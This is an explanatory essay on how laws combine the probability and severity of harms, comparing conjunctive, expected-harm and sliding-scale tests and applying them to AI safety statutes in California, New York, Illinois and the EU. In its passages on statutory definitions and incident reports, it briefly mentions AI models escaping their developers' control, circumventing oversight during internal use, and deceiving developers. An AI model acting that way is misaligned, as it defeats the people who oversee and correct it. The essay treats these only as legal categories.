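# Conjunctive risk thresholds in law and low-probability catastrophic harms from AI

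## How a law can combine the probability and the severity of a harm

A conjunctive risk threshold is a legal test that a harm meets only if it is both likely enough and severe enough. A harm that misses either minimum falls outside the law, no matter how far it exceeds the other. Legislators write such tests to keep statutes from covering trivial or far-fetched harms. The AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois use a test of this kind. They concern a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from the most powerful AI models.

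Tail risks, which are harms of low probability and extreme severity, pose a difficulty. Some dangers that researchers connect with AI, such as a biological weapons attack or the loss of human control over AI systems, could kill very large numbers of people but may be unlikely in any given year. Such a harm can far exceed the severity minimum and still fall below the probability minimum. Whether a law excludes it depends on where the law sets the minimums and how it combines probability and severity.

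The usual definition of risk leaves open how to combine probability and severity. ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many international safety standards are based, defines risk as the "combination" of the probability of a harm and its severity (*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, 2025), and the EU's AI Act uses nearly the same words. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that "combination" could mean multiplying the two, weighing the harm against the benefits of a system and the costs of regulating it, or examining one component before the other. The EU has not published a method for the calculation.

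A threshold in a statute can decide whom the law covers, what a company has to assess, or when the state may intervene. Under the EU Act, for instance, a provider whose system appears on a list of sensitive uses can take it out of the high-risk class by judging that it poses no significant risk. A provider that stays in the class has to assess the risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. The Act prohibits some practices outright. For tail risks, the threshold for coverage matters most, because nobody has a duty to study a harm that fails it, and a mistaken estimate of the harm's probability may go uncorrected for years.

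Many AI rules defer the question of probability by using a proxy for risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish risk thresholds, which state a likelihood and a severity, from thresholds for model capability and for the computing power used in training. Computing power is easy to measure but a very imperfect guide to risk, so they would use it only as a first filter. Risk thresholds address what society cares about, but they need estimates that are much harder to make.

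### The rules and their formulas

Let *p* be the probability of a harmful event in a year and *n* the number of people it would kill. A statute could instead measure severity in injuries, money or interference with rights, though the last is harder to measure.

The **conjunctive test** has one minimum for each:

*p* ≥ *a* and *n* ≥ *b*

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published a criterion of this kind for large industrial sites in 2001. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if such an accident is estimated to happen more often than 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. It warned that the figures might not suit other hazards,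 such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

Company policies can take the same form. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI developer's framework, which covers only risks that meet all four of its criteria: the outcome must be plausible, catastrophic, impossible to bring about in the same way with existing tools, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. The plausibility criterion is a mild test of likelihood, because an outcome counts as plausible, however unlikely it is, if the company can identify a causal pathway and define a threat scenario that it can simulate.

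An **expected-harm test** multiplies probability by severity, adds up the results over all the possible outcomes, and compares the total with a single figure:

Σ (*p* × *n*) ≥ *h*

Here a high value of one factor can make up for a low value of the other, which a conjunctive test never allows.

A **sliding scale** keeps a minimum probability but lowers it as the possible harm grows:

*p* ≥ *k* / *n*^α

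The constant *k* sets the general strictness, and the exponent α sets how fast the required probability falls as the harm grows. Engineers have long used limits of this kind for the chance of *n* or more deaths from dams and chemical plants. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, calls the limit line risk-neutral when α is 1, meaning that the probability limit falls by a factor of 10 when the number of deaths rises tenfold. For a single event, this is equivalent to the expected-harm test. When α is 2, the line is risk-averse, and the same rise in deaths lowers the limit by a factor of 100. The Dutch reference line for industrial installations sets α at 2 and *k* at 1 in 1,000. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's report *Environmental Project No. 1269* (2009) found that European practice was converging on this line.

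By contrast, the British regulator's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered major-accident sites and has since been withdrawn, drew a line with α at 1 through the point of 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000. It also made expected loss of life the preferred measure, because recent research had questioned the use of an explicit mathematical aversion to large accidents. HSE has therefore used the same pair of numbers both as a conjunctive test and as a point on a sliding scale. All of these engineering lines mark how much risk an installation may impose, but a legislature could use the same line to mark where regulation begins.

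A **severity-only test** drops probability:

*n* ≥ *b*

Gasiola and colleagues read one of the EU Act's bans as a rule of this type. The ban, which has exceptions, covers police use of live facial recognition and other real-time biometric identification in public places. In their reading, it is based on the gravity of the interference with rights, not on an estimate of how often harm will follow.

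Lastly, a **de minimis floor** removes every event below some very small probability *f* before another rule applies:

count an event only if *p* ≥ *f*

A de minimis floor works arithmetically like the probability half of a conjunctive test, since both exclude risks below a set probability. Lawmakers set a de minimis floor where they think a risk is too small for anyone to bother with, often around one in a million. The probability floor in a conjunctive test may be far higher and exclude risks that nobody would call negligible.

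### Four scenarios

The figures in this example are hypothetical and are not estimates of AI risk. Suppose a government faces four possible events, each with a fixed chance of happening in a year. It could adopt one of four tests. A conjunctive test would require both a probability of at least 1 percent and at least 50 deaths. An expected-harm test would require at least 5 expected deaths a year. A third test would use the same expected-harm threshold but exclude events with a probability below one in a million, a cutoff known as a de minimis floor. A severity-only test would require at least 50 deaths, regardless of probability.

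| Scenario | Yearly probability | Deaths | Expected deaths | Conjunctive | Expected harm | Expected harm with floor | Severity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20 | 18 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | 2% | 500 | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | 1 in 10,000 | 100 million | 10,000 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | 1 in 1 billion | 8 billion | 8 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The conjunctive test covers only B. It misses C, whose expected harm is a thousand times B's and makes up more than 99 percent of the total for all four risks. A regulator who used this test and eliminated every risk it covered would prevent 10 of the 10,036 expected deaths a year.

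This result depends on the level of the probability floor as well as on the word "and". Lowering the floor from 1 percent to 1 in 10,000 would make the conjunctive test cover C as well as B, and lowering it to 1 in a billion would add D. At 5 percent the test would cover nothing, because A, the only event that likely, kills too few people. Where the statute expresses the floor in a word such as "material", whoever interprets the word decides whether the law covers C.

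A law based on HSE's figures could include or exclude C, depending on the shape of its rule. If the law set a pair of minimums, 50 deaths and a frequency of more than 1 in 5,000 a year, it would exclude C, which is half as frequent as the rule requires. If it extended those figures along HSE's later line, with α at 1, the tolerable frequency for 100 million deaths would be 1 in 10 billion a year, and C's frequency is a million times higher. HSE devised its criterion for chemical sites and never proposed extending it this far, but the arithmetic is the same for any law that has to choose between a pair of minimums and a line.

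Expected harm also has a weakness, which Gasiola and colleagues point out: an extremely severe harm can count as a minimal risk if its probability is small enough. Scenario D just passes with the threshold at 5 deaths, but at 9 it would drop out while A, with its 20 deaths, stayed in. Someone who thinks the death of nearly everyone alive is more than 8 billion times as bad as one death will find this perverse. The objection does not apply to C, which the expected-harm test ranks far above the other scenarios.

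Setting α to 2 in the sliding scale addresses the worry about D, because the scale then compares *p* × *n*² instead of *p* × *n*. The order becomes C, D, B, A, and D's score is nearly thirteen million times B's, although D has fewer expected deaths. C ranks first under both exponents, but they reflect different views of how much worse one enormous disaster is than many small ones with the same total deaths.

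Legislators can also mix the rules. Gasiola and colleagues describe a "severity-first" approach, which they think the EU Act implies. A regulator screens for severity first and estimates probability only for the events that remain. "Probability-first" reverses this. They stress that the order matters, but it makes no difference with two fixed minimums, because the same events pass both in either order. It does matter if the second stage is a different kind of test. For example, if the second stage is the expected-harm test of 5 deaths, a first screen for 50 deaths leaves B, C and D, while a first screen for 1 percent leaves A and B.

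### What the probability is a probability of

Every formula above treats *p* as given, but its value depends on how someone describes the event. In Gasiola and colleagues' example, the chance that a single exchange with an AI system causes harm is usually low, while the chance that at least one exchange causes harm during the year may be high. They fear "risk hacking", in which companies pick the description that keeps them below the threshold.

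The choice of time period also affects whether a scenario clears the floor. Scenario B has a 2 percent chance of occurring in a year, which clears a 1 percent floor, but its chance in a month is about 0.17 percent, which is too low. Scenario C falls below the floor over one year, but if its annual chance stays constant, the probability of at least one such event passes 1 percent after 101 years. Koessler and colleagues note that aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour and nuclear regulators set them per reactor-year. They suggest that twelve months may suit AI companies' business cycle, but acknowledge that a biological weapon may take several years to develop and would then fall outside the period.

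Dividing a hazard into parts has a similar effect. If B could come about by three equally likely routes, each would have a chance of roughly 0.67 percent, and a conjunctive test applied to each route separately would cover none of them. The expected deaths across the three routes would still total 10. Koessler and colleagues explain that a limit should be stricter when it applies to a shorter period or a narrower set of scenarios. US rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). The regulator later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, about the same total. A statute that names neither a period nor a set of scenarios gives no basis for such an adjustment.

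It also matters whether the probability floor applies to the event or to each person exposed. When HSE advises on new housing near chemical plants, it raises no safety objection if a resident's risk of death is below 1 in a million a year. An example from TU Delft shows what a per-person measure can miss. If a car has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing someone through a technical fault, a thousand such cars will rarely cause a death, but ten million will cause about a hundred deaths a year, even though the risk to the individual is the same.

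If the victims in each of the four scenarios were spread at random among 8 billion people, each person's yearly risk would be about 1.25 in a million in C and only one to a few in a billion in A, B and D. A one-in-a-million floor on personal risk would then keep only C, whereas the conjunctive test kept only B.

### The size of a risk and the standard of proof

The size of a risk is separate from how sure a decision-maker must be that the risk is as large as the law requires. Both are probabilities, and lawyers have often confused them. In *Causation in Toxic Torts* (1986), a study of lawsuits over harmful substances, Steve Gold calls the size of the risk "fact probability" and the strength of the court's conviction "belief probability".

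Gold gives the example of a car that crashes after a traffic light fails to turn red. The city argues that the car could not have stopped even if the light had worked. Either it could have or it could not, so the fact has no intermediate probability. Under the ordinary civil standard, a jury that hears evidence about the car's speed and brakes need only be more than 50 percent confident in the driver's claim that it could have stopped. If the jury instead had no evidence about this car and knew only that 53 of 100 cars chosen at random would have stopped, the 53 percent would describe cars in general. The jury could be certain of that figure and still have no idea whether this car could have stopped.

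Evidence in suits over toxic substances is nearly always statistical, and Gold found that courts merged the two probabilities into a single requirement that causation be more than 50 percent likely. This left courts with no standard for how firmly they had to believe the statistics. In *O'Gara v. United States*, a case about swine flu vaccine, the judge rejected the plaintiff's study partly because its assumptions were neither the only reasonable ones nor the most reasonable, a far stricter test than the ordinary standard.

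A legislature can set separate requirements for the probability and the severity of a harm, and can set the required probability well below one half. In *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an asylum seeker can have a "well-founded fear" of persecution without showing that persecution is more likely than not. The same immigration law did require that showing for withholding deportation.

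The distinction matters a great deal for a conjunctive threshold. Under the 1 percent test, a regulator must prove that scenario B has at least a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and a court applying the civil standard must find that statement more likely true than false. If the court instead requires the 500 deaths themselves to be more likely than not, it raises the floor from 1 percent to just over 50 percent, and none of the four scenarios meets the test.

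Keeping the two apart still leaves a difficulty. Experts might have two theories about scenario C. Under the first, which they think is 90 percent likely to be right, the yearly chance of C is zero. Under the second, which they think is 10 percent likely to be right, it is 1 in 1,000. The weighted average is 1 in 10,000, the figure in the table, and expected deaths are 10,000 a year. But a court that must choose the more probable theory will find that the risk is zero, and even a pure expected-harm test based on that finding will exclude C.

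## What current AI laws require before a risk counts

AI statutes tend to quantify severity but not likelihood. The laws of California, New York and Illinois set numerical thresholds for deaths, injuries and dollar losses, but on likelihood they require only that a risk be "foreseeable and material", and they define neither word. The European Union's AI Act defines risk without a minimum probability or severity. Whether a danger like scenario C counts therefore depends on how people interpret a few words and on what each law uses them for.

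### Catastrophic risk in three states

California acted first, in September 2025. Its law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk in terms that the other two states adopted almost word for word. New York passed a different law in 2025 and then replaced its whole text. The governor signed the replacement, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

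Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that on July 6, 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law and the first to require yearly independent audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, but doesn't require the audits or published safety plans until a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Act's definition "virtually identical" to those in the other two states' laws.

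Under all three acts, a risk is catastrophic only if it passes every one of these tests:

- It is foreseeable.
- It is material.
- What the developer does with a frontier model would "materially contribute" to the harm.
- More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage exceeds $1 billion.
- All of that harm comes from a single incident.
- In the incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escapes the control of its developer or user.

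"Foreseeable" limits the law to what a developer could anticipate. That is a weak limit on probability, since people can foresee many things they think very unlikely. In California it should rarely exclude the dangers that worry AI researchers. The legislature named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as possible catastrophic risks in its findings, so a developer would struggle to argue later that nobody could have foreseen such harms.

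"Material" has two plausible readings. One is that it sets a minimum likelihood. The acts already define severity in numbers, and "foreseeable" already covers what a developer can anticipate, so "material", if it adds anything, presumably requires that the harm be more than a remote possibility. This reading makes the definition a conjunctive threshold.

On the other reading, a risk is material if it is important enough overall, so a very large harm can make up for a low probability. Securities law uses the word in roughly this way. A 1 in 10,000 chance of 100 million deaths could then be material even if the same chance of 51 deaths were not. Above a fixed minimum severity, the required probability would fall as the harm grew. Some of the surrounding text supports this reading. The legislatures of California and New York both declared that safety depends partly on developers taking care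 "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", and California's act directs courts to construe it liberally. But the declaration concerns how much care developers should take, not which risks the definition includes.

The conjunctive reading fits the structure of the sentence better, but it doesn't settle how high the probability floor is. One argument for a low floor is that legislators who listed help with biological weapons presumably thought some risks of this kind would qualify, and a floor that excluded all of them would leave the entry without effect. This argument supports covering the category as a whole, but it gives much less support for covering a particular model whose developer puts the chance of contributing to an attack at 1 in 10,000.

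The acts refer to a risk that the developer's activities "will" materially contribute to the deaths. As with the standard of proof discussed above, "will" describes the outcome whose risk is in question and does not require the deaths to be more likely than not.

Regulators in the three states have unequal power to clarify what "material" means. New York's act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can make rules to implement the law, so it could explain the term or even set a numerical threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but not the definition of "catastrophic risk". The state's Office of Emergency Services can make regulations under the act, but their purpose is to recognize federal reporting rules as equivalent. Illinois asks its emergency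 management agency to recommend updates to the law, starting in 2029. Until someone settles the meaning, each developer has to choose an interpretation when it writes its safety plan, and an attorney general who disagrees has to persuade a court.

#### Contribution, incidents and listed causes

The other parts of the definition exclude some disasters for reasons unrelated to probability. A model can materially contribute to a harm without being its only cause, so its contribution can still count when a terrorist decides to build the weapon. But if a skilled group would have built the weapon anyway and the model saved it two days, the contribution might be too small even if the attack was likely.

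The requirement also ties the risk to one developer and, on its face, to one model. Suppose ten companies each had a model with an independent 0.2 percent yearly chance of contributing to a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 2 percent a year. If a risk had to reach 1 percent a year to be material, none of the companies would have a material risk to assess. The acts don't specify a time period either, so a company could reach a different conclusion by estimating the risk over a model's whole life instead of a year.

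The "single incident" requirement rules out adding smaller harms together. Sixty deaths would reach the minimum if a model helped one poisoner cause them all in one attack, but not if it helped 60 poisoners kill one person each. The requirement matters little for a sudden pandemic. It could matter for a loss of control that unfolds gradually, or for malicious software that spreads through hospitals in twenty cities over a month, which might count as one incident or twenty.

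The list of causes also leaves out some harms regardless of how likely they are or how many people they kill. The cyberattack entry covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight, so it excludes an attack on a power grid in which a hacker closely supervises the model. The list also doesn't cover a blackout caused by a model that malfunctions while running the grid, if there is no crime and the model doesn't escape control.

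All three acts also exclude some risks that would otherwise qualify. They exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, but information that people can get only from another foundation model does not count as public. They exclude lawful activity of the federal government, which could include a military use with very many victims. They also exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. Damage to intangible property counts towards the $1 billion, but a fall in the value of shares does not.

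### What the definition decides

Probability plays no part in deciding which companies these laws cover. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company above both lines has to publish a safety plan even if it believes that its models are harmless. A company that trains below the computing line has no such duty, even if it believes the opposite. (The weaknesses of computing power as a trigger come up in a later section.)

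The risk definition instead shapes what covered companies have to do, and it matters more for some duties than for others.

Large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a set of protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The framework has to explain how the company decides whether a model has capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk, and how it responds to the "potential" for one. These phrases weaken the minimum probability requirement, since a company can hardly tell whether a risk is material without first looking at it. On this view, the acts require at least a preliminary look at dangers that may turn out to be remote. But each company defines its own thresholds, and nothing in the acts clearly forbids setting them so that a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic never triggers a closer assessment.

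A company that includes unlikely disasters in its framework is then legally bound to follow what it wrote about them. California's act penalizes a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to comply with its own framework. New York allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, normally every three months. Internal use matters for loss of control because a model can circumvent oversight inside the company before any customer has access to it. A finding that the risk is small does not by itself remove the duty to summarize an assessment, but a company that never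 made an assessment has nothing to summarize.

The acts also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company whose published low estimate proves badly wrong has therefore not necessarily broken the law.

**Incident reports.** The minimums do not apply to some events. A developer must report the theft or unauthorized modification of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model), or loss of control of a model, if it results in even one death or injury. California requires the report within 15 days, and New York and Illinois require it within 72 hours. All three states require disclosure to an appropriate authority within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

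Two other kinds of reportable incident depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. One is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Suppose a model helps an attacker release a pathogen that kills 60 people, and the developer had reasonably thought the chance of this was one in a million. Under a literal reading, this was not a "catastrophic risk" before the release because the risk was not material, so the deaths do not count as the materialization of one. A court would probably be reluctant to accept that argument, and the event itself would be evidence that the estimate was too low. But the example shows a problem that can arise when a law uses a forward-looking probability test to classify past events.

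The other kind is a model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Such evidence might raise the estimated chance of a disaster a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in 10,000. Whether the developer has to report the incident may depend on whether "materially" describes the size of the increase or the resulting level of risk.

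California's whistleblower protections cover employees who work on assessing or managing the risk of such incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. This combines two likelihood tests, because the danger must be substantial and must come from a risk that is already foreseeable and material. An employee worried about a remote but enormous harm is therefore in a weaker position than one who expects a smaller, likely harm.

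Two features of the act reduce the problem. "Reasonable cause to believe" is a low standard of proof, so the employee doesn't have to show that the danger is real. The act also separately protects employees who report a violation of its transparency rules, and reporting a violation requires no judgment about danger. An employee who fears a tail risk is therefore much better protected if they can point to a breach of the company's published framework. The earlier, engrossed text of the Illinois bill contained the same two grounds for protection. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section.

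None of the three acts bans a company from releasing a model because the risk is too high, even if the risk meets the act's definition. A risk that falls outside the definition may go unassessed and undisclosed.

### The "unreasonable risk" wording that lawmakers dropped

Earlier bills in California and New York did include a ban, with a different test. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a working group, which recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. SB 53 was an attempt to put those recommendations into law, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety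 Newsletter #63*.

The word "unreasonable" sets no minimum probability. Reasonableness ordinarily depends on how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how much it would cost to prevent, so a very small chance of an enormous disaster can be unreasonable if precautions cost little. SB 1047 did not spell out this weighing. It listed four relevant but not conclusive considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. Seriously investigating a remote danger would have improved a developer's legal position, whatever the probability turned out to be.

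The bill also required developers to assess, before release, whether a model was "reasonably capable" of causing or enabling a critical harm. This question concerns what a model can do, so a developer could answer yes while believing that the harm would almost certainly never happen. Only the ban and the duties of care depended on whether the risk was unreasonable.

Its severity test was looser than the one in SB 53. Critical harm included "mass casualties", with no minimum number, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes committed by a model with limited human oversight counted if they caused either mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The cyberattack entry covered a series of attacks as well as a single one, and it included attacks in which a model gave a human precise instructions. A final entry covered other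 grave harms of comparable severity. Most of the gaps described above, such as the one for hacking under human supervision, come from the narrower list in SB 53 that replaced this one.

The first version of New York's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025) barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that this gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable. The objection is fair in that a standard flexible enough to cover unlikely catastrophes gives companies little guidance about which ones it covers.

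But the same bill contained the most demanding likelihood test of these state texts. Harm inflicted by another person would count only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts this narrower standard with California's. If "probable" has its everyday meaning, the clause would exclude nearly every tail risk that involves misuse, because a mass-casualty attack is hardly ever the probable result of releasing a model. The bill would then have set a stricter test for a model that helps a terrorist than for one that acts alone. The 2026 replacement dropped both the "probable consequence" clause and the ban on deployment.

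### The European Union's several tests

The EU's AI Act defines risk once, in Article 3(2), but uses different tests for different purposes. Some of its bans require a minimum likelihood of harm. Gasiola and colleagues point to Article 5(1)(b), which bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities only if they cause or are "reasonably likely" to cause someone "significant harm". For harms that have not yet happened, this test is conjunctive, because "reasonably likely" sets a minimum probability and "significant harm" sets a minimum severity. The ban on emotion recognition at work contains neither phrase and covers the practice itself, except for medical or safety purposes.

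Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement. As described earlier, Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk. The Act gives some indicative conditions for this exemption but no general criterion or number. Article 7 allows the European Commission to add a use to the list if its risk is equivalent to or greater than the risk from uses already there. The result of this comparison can depend on how one combines probability and severity. A new use with a tiny chance of a huge accident may rank above or below one that regularly treats job applicants unfairly. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks until the remaining risk is acceptable.

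For the catastrophes that the American laws describe, the most important part of the Act is its rules on general-purpose AI models. Article 3(65) defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the most capable of these models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact must come from the models' reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider must then assess and mitigate possible systemic risks. In form, the definition again combines two requirements, foreseeability and significant impact, but it has no equivalent of "material", and a merely possible risk is enough to require an assessment.

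The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to show compliance, goes further for four risks. A company that signs its safety and security chapter must always identify and analyze:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyber offense
- harmful manipulation of people

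The company has to treat these four dangers as systemic risks of its model, while for others it first works out whether they are. For the four, it gathers evidence, tests the model and builds scenarios before it estimates the probability and severity of the harm. So a company has to study scenario C even if it thinks its probability is 1 in 10,000.

Probability can still matter at the end, when the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. Under the Code, companies define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities and may add estimates of the risk itself, but the Code sets no acceptable probability. The Code therefore ensures that somebody examines these four tail risks, but a small probability of immense harm may not lead to stronger safeguards.

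The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to give companies more time. The amendment delayed the duties for high-risk uses in Annex III by 16 months and those for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws by 12 months, according to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Annex III duties now start on December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the telecommunications regulator AKOS. Legislators also added two bans that start on December 2, 2026, bringing the total to ten. The amendment did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, so the rules most relevant to catastrophic risk remain in place.

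### How to read "combination"

The delay gives the Commission time to explain how probability and severity combine, which Gasiola and colleagues think it will have to do. They start from the blind spot of expected harm described above, where an extreme harm counts as minimal risk because it is so unlikely. Like a spam filter, a system that could cause such a harm would then face no mandatory requirements under the Act, which only encourages providers of minimal-risk systems to adopt voluntary codes.

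They argue that the Act cannot mean this calculation alone, because its rules also depend on a system's purpose and the costs of regulation. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition in the workplace but permits it for medical purposes, even though the interference with a worker's rights may be just as great. They propose a balancing analysis with four quantities: the expected harm without regulation, the benefits of the system's purpose, the reduction in expected harm from regulation, and the costs of regulation to companies and authorities. Under this analysis, a system belongs in the lowest class that brings the balanced risk down to an acceptable level.

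Balancing alone does not remove the blind spot, because two of the four quantities it weighs are expected harms. Gasiola and colleagues therefore add the severity-first approach, which they find in the structure of the Act. Legislators banned some practices because of the gravity of the interference, and filled Annex III with uses whose effects would be severe. Probability becomes relevant afterwards, when a provider shows under Article 6(3) that harm is unlikely. In Gasiola and colleagues' account, a very low probability may move a practice from the prohibited class to the high-risk class, where it is still regulated.

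This is a convincing description of how the Act's lists work, but it is weaker evidence than it looks that EU law gives weight to improbable catastrophes. The main example is the ban on live facial recognition by police in public places. If the harm is an interference with privacy, it happens nearly every time the police switch the system on, so legislators could ignore its probability. The ban therefore doesn't show how EU law treats a harm whose probability is 1 in 10,000. The Code's four mandatory risks are better evidence for such harms, because a company has to start with the severity and consider the likelihood later.

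The severity-first approach also lets companies dismiss some risks at the second stage by estimating their probability at zero. Gasiola and colleagues contrast two ways to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. A frequentist, who relies on observed frequencies, may put it at zero, while a Bayesian starts with a prior estimate and gets a figure above zero. If the law accepts the frequentist method, a company has a reason to collect as little data as possible, since harms it never observes will have an estimated probability of zero. Even a catastrophic harm then counts as no risk, whether the law multiplies severity by probability or weighs them some other way. Gasiola and colleagues recommend that companies give estimates under several interpretations of probability, because no single one suits every case.

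### Where the probability floors stand

Few statutes explicitly require a "high" probability. The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities comes close with "reasonably likely", as did New York's since-repealed "probable consequence". Other statutes imply a minimum probability through words like "material" and "significant", but how high that minimum is remains unsettled. The American definition is more naturally read as conjunctive, but a court or regulator could set the minimum at 1 in 20 or 1 in 100,000 without contradicting the text.

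The table sorts the texts by how they treat probability and severity. "Combined" means that the law weighs the two together, with no separate minimum for either.

| Text | Likelihood | Severity | What the test affects | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act (2026), Illinois SB 315 | "Foreseeable and material" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion, in one incident | Safety plans, risk summaries, some incident reports; whistleblower protection in California | Conjunctive, unless "material" weighs both |
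| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Unreasonable risk" | Mass casualties, $500 million for some causes, or comparable harm | Whether a developer may release a model | Combined, above a severity minimum |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, replaced) | "Unreasonable risk"; "probable consequence" if another person does the harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Whether a developer may deploy a model | Combined; conjunctive for misuse by others |
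| EU AI Act, Articles 3(2), 7 and 9 | Probability, with no stated minimum | Severity, with no stated minimum | Additions to the high-risk list; risk management | Combined |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | "Reasonably likely", if harm has not yet occurred | "Significant harm" | A ban | Conjunctive |
| EU AI Act, Annex III and Article 6(3) | Considered after listing | Uses listed for their severe effects | High-risk duties | Severity-first, as Gasiola and colleagues read it |
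| EU AI Act, Article 3(65) | "Actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects | Significant impact on the EU market | Duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Conjunctive, with a low floor |
| EU Code of Practice, four specified risks | None before analysis | Set by the list of risks | What signatories must analyze | Severity-first |

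## The case that these thresholds leave out unlikely catastrophes

For some hazards, nearly all the danger comes from unlikely events, so a law that sets a minimum probability can leave most of it out. Asteroids are the best-measured example (figures from Parson 2007, *The Big One*). An object 100 meters across, big enough to destroy a large city, hits the Earth every few thousand years. One 10 kilometers across, which would kill most or all people, hits every 50 to 100 million years. Impacts of all sizes add up to between 1,000 and 10,000 expected deaths a year, almost all of them from the largest and rarest. A law that ignored any impact less likely than 1 in 10,000 a year would still cover the loss of a city but would leave out nearly all the expected deaths.

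Parson was reviewing *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), in which Richard Posner, a US federal judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, argued that governments neglect dangers of this kind. Posner tried to show that they deserve attention even on conservative assumptions. He valued a life at $50,000, although the US government used about $7 million for health regulations, and counted 12 billion lives, half of them in future generations. Even so, human extinction came to a loss of $600 trillion, which makes a one-in-a-million chance of it in a given year an expected loss of $600 million. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, reviewing the book in 2005, thought it showed that cost-benefit analysis has no built-in bias against regulation.

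Both reviewers complain that the numbers are rough. One of Posner's four main risks was a particle accelerator accident that would turn the Earth into a small lump of exotic matter. According to Parson, a European team of physicists put the chance at no more than 1 in 500 million a year, and an American team at no more than 1 in 500,000. Using Posner's dollar values, the expected loss is at most $1.2 million a year by the first estimate and at most $1.2 billion by the second, so the method gives little guidance on how much to spend. It does support the more modest claim that a low probability is not enough by itself to dismiss a risk, whereas a conjunctive threshold excludes a risk for that reason alone.

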